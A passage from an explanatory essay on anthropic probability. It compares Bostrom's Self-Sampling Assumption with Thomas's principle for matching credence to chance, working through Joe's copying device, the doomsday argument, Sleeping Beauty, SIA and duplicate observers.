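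Everyone who waits for a coin toss has information of this kind, since they know who they are and that the toss has not happened yet. Normally it gives them no reason to depart from 1/2. Bostrom agrees and says it matters only in special cases such as Joe's, but the only reason he gives for treating Joe's case differently is that SSA implies he should. Calling the evidence inadmissible makes SSA consistent with the Principal Principle but does not independently support the 99.9%.

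Bostrom finds these results "deeply counterintuitive". They depend on a reference class that includes all observers, and he suggests the lesson may be to use a narrower one. If Joe's reference class left out the copies, he would be certain to be first whatever the device showed. Both a and b would be 1, so the probability of a zero would stay at 10%.

A narrower reference class must still allow the uses of SSA that Bostrom wants to keep, such as the dungeon and testing theories of a universe so large that somebody somewhere makes every possible observation. Testing those theories depends on how common an observation is among observers. In 2001 Bostrom considered it an open question whether any restriction could do all this. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) maintained that a developed theory of observation selection effects lets someone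 reject both the doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption (SIA).

### When credence should match the chance

Learning that he is first multiplies Joe's odds of a zero by 10,001. His credence in a zero can therefore match the 10% chance before he learns this or afterwards, but not both. SSA matches credence to chance beforehand, when Joe knows how the device works but not whether he is the original or a copy. Thomas argues that credence should match chance afterwards.

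His reason is that the Principal Principle is supposed to guide people in ordinary circumstances, when they know who they are and roughly where they are in time. Hardly anyone could use a principle that applied only to people who knew nothing about their own position.

Thomas's version applies when a person's evidence is *fully self-locating*, meaning that in each possible course of events the evidence leaves open, it fits only one person at one time. The person's credence in an outcome should then equal the outcome's chance, given everything else they know about the world. The outcome must be described without words such as "I", "here" or "now". To show why, Thomas imagines that a coin toss decides which of two twins sits in which of two dark sheds, and that both twins then forget which one they are. Each can say that there was a 1/2 chance of his being in this shed, yet he is certain that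 he is in it.

Words like "I" cause similar trouble for deference to any expert. Gallow (2020) points out in *Expert Deference De Se* that a patient should not match their credence in "I am sick" to the doctor's credence in "I am sick", because the doctor's thought is about the doctor. In *Two-dimensional de se Chance Deference*, Gallow (2023) develops a principle for chances that is meant to handle both people who have lost track of the time and chance outcomes that a person can know about without evidence, as the twin knows that he is in this shed.

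Thomas does not discuss Joe, but his principle applies directly. Exactly one person is the first observer whether the device shows zero or another digit, so Joe's evidence is fully self-locating, and his credence in a zero should be 10%. If the odds of a zero are 1 to 9 after Joe learns that he is first, they must have been 10,001 times lower before, or 1 to 90,009.

| | SSA | Thomas's principle |
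|---|---|---|
| Probability of a zero before Joe knows which observer he is | 10% | about 0.001% |
| Probability of being first if the device shows zero | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of being first if it shows another digit | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Probability of a zero after he learns that he is first | 99.9% | 10% |

The two methods give the evidence the same strength and differ only in their starting point. By the same reasoning, people in 2100 who know their place in history should put the probability of a gamma-ray burst at 90%, whatever UN++ has resolved to do.

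The principle also blocks the doomsday argument. In Thomas's example, there is a 1/2 chance that 100 billion people will ever live and a 1/2 chance that 100 quadrillion will. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. SSA would make the smaller total a million times more likely than the larger one, but on Thomas's principle each total still has a probability of 1/2.

The drawback is that, before learning your birth rank, you should have been a million times more confident in the larger total. Thomas admits that this would be "ridiculously" confident, but replies that someone with no information about their own position is already in a ridiculous situation, so we shouldn't rely on our intuitions about what they ought to believe. This is a reasonable defence, because nobody has ever been in that situation, while people with ordinary self-knowledge use chances all the time.

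Many predictions about extinction do not come with chances. Thomas suggests that when people call two futures equally likely, they usually assume they know who they are. If so, their judgement already accounts for their birth rank, and adjusting for it again would be a mistake.

### Sleeping Beauty

The same question arises within a single life in the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, knowing that a fair coin will decide how often she wakes. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of that day, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes without knowing the day, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* answer 1/2, and *thirders* answer 1/3.

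Thomas's principle gives heads a probability of 1/3. If someone tells Beauty it is Monday, one moment fits her evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. "Heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must therefore be equally likely before she learns the day. If she instead learns that either the coin landed heads and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday, one moment again fits each result, so these two possibilities must also be equally likely beforehand. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only one includes heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

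Beauty gets a different result on Monday if she is a halfer who follows SSA and treats her two possible wakings after tails like two observers. Her credence in heads starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Since the toss need not happen until Monday night, she would be 67% confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. In the draft paper *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) show that the problem can begin earlier. If Sunday also counts as one of the moments Beauty could be in, there are two such moments if the coin lands heads and three if it lands tails. She should then be 60% confident in heads on Sunday, before the experiment starts.

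David Lewis defended the halfer answer and held that Beauty has inadmissible evidence once she learns that it is Monday. Thomas finds this hard to justify, because her evidence then is so similar to her evidence on Sunday night, when everyone agrees that her credence should be 1/2. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, thirders usually say that Beauty has inadmissible evidence when she first wakes. Thomas does not need to say this, because his principle does not apply directly until her evidence fits only one moment for each result.

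The thirder answer has its own drawback because it violates *Reflection*, the rule that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, but she is certain that it will be 1/3 when she wakes. Bayes's theorem guarantees that the two match for someone who only gains information, but Beauty also loses track of the day. Thomas holds that a person's credences should depend on their present evidence, whatever they believed earlier, and this view allows for forgetting.

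Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, tries to keep all of these rules. He assigns 1/2 to "the coin landed heads" and 1/3 to "the coin landed heads and it is Monday". But when Beauty wakes, she knows that the two statements are either both true or both false, so it is hard to see how she could use both numbers when deciding on a bet.

### How this differs from SIA

Before Joe learns that he is first, Thomas's principle favours the outcomes that produce more people, as SIA does. The general rule is to multiply the chance of an outcome by the average number of people who would have your evidence if it happened, then divide by the average number across all outcomes. For Joe, that overall average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10,001, or 9,001. His credence in a zero before he knows his position is therefore 0.1 × 1/9,001, the 0.001% in the table.

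Thomas rejects the defence of SIA that compares existence to random selection from a pool, as Olum's story of the volunteers does. He says that even if some process did pick real people from a stock of possible ones, you might be able to know without evidence that you exist, and then your existence could not support one hypothesis over another. He instead derives the preference for large populations from the way chances guide people who know who they are. For example, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars can both use the same chances of a volcanic eruption because each knows which of the two they are.

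Dogramaci and colleagues describe a version of SIA in which credence matches chance at two stages. It assigns a probability to the world existing without you, and that probability is higher in worlds with fewer people. Joe's credence in a zero then matches the 10% chance before he takes his own existence into account, falls to 0.001% when he does, and returns to 10% when he learns that he is first. Dogramaci and colleagues also prove that any view on which credence matches chance at both stages must treat "I exist" as different evidence from "someone exists", provided that it gives every possible position a nonzero probability. Someone who finds it absurd to assign a probability to their own non-existence can still accept Thomas's principle, but must give up the match at the earlier stage.

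### Replies in defence of SSA

John Leslie, a supporter of the doomsday argument, rejected the conclusion that someone in Adam's position could predict such an event. According to Bostrom, Leslie thought that SSA works properly only if the relevant part of the future is already all but determined. SSA would then not apply to Joe, whose device is truly random. But if the device had already chosen its digit and hidden it, SSA would apparently apply again, and Joe's credence would rise from 10% to 99.9% even though he had learned nothing about the digit. Bostrom did not think that determinism mattered, and said we could still judge SSA by what it would imply in a deterministic world.

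Other defenders say that SSA comes close to matching known chances in realistic cases, because there are so many observers. In Joe's case, for example, there could be other observers in his reference class who live elsewhere in the universe whatever his device shows.

| Other observers | Joe's credence in a zero under SSA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 10.1% |

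With a million other observers, the 10,000 copies barely change the size of the reference class, so the conflict with physics almost disappears. The reply is much weaker if humans are alone, because the UN++ plan would multiply the number of observers by 1,000. The reply also means that Joe can't say how likely his own device is to show a zero until he has estimated the population of distant planets. Under Thomas's principle, Joe's credence is 10% in every row.

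### Duplicates

Thomas's principle has a problem that he does not claim to have solved. The universe may be so large that it contains exact or nearly exact duplicates of you and your surroundings. Your evidence would then fit more than one person, and you could no longer simply match your credence to the chance.

He gives a version of the doomsday example in which the larger population consists of a million distant groups, each a duplicate of the 100 billion people in the smaller one. Even if you knew your birth rank within your group and had studied everything visible through telescopes, you could not tell which group you were in. Thomas's general rule would make you a million times more confident in the larger population, although the two have equal chances. This is close to the reasoning of the Presumptuous Philosopher, who favours a theory because it implies more observers.

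The copies in Joe's story can cause the same problem. Suppose each one wakes in an identical room with all of Joe's memories and believes the device has not yet run. Joe's evidence now fits 10,001 people if the digit is not zero, so his credence in a zero falls from 10% to about 0.001%. The copies' memories affect the device no more than Joe's place in history does, so Thomas can't claim that his account always keeps credence in line with known chances.

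There is at least a good reason for this departure. If the experiment were run in many separate universes, only about one in 90,000 of the people with Joe's evidence would be in a universe where the device showed zero. If Joe can tell that he is the original, the proportion is one in ten. In both cases, the probability Thomas's rule gives to a zero matches the proportion of people with that evidence who would be right to expect one, whereas SSA gives the original Joe a probability of 99.9%.

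Thomas accepts that we should give more credence to worlds with many duplicates of us. He adds that this does not affect ordinary uses of chance, because the expected number of our duplicates does not usually depend on how a coin lands.
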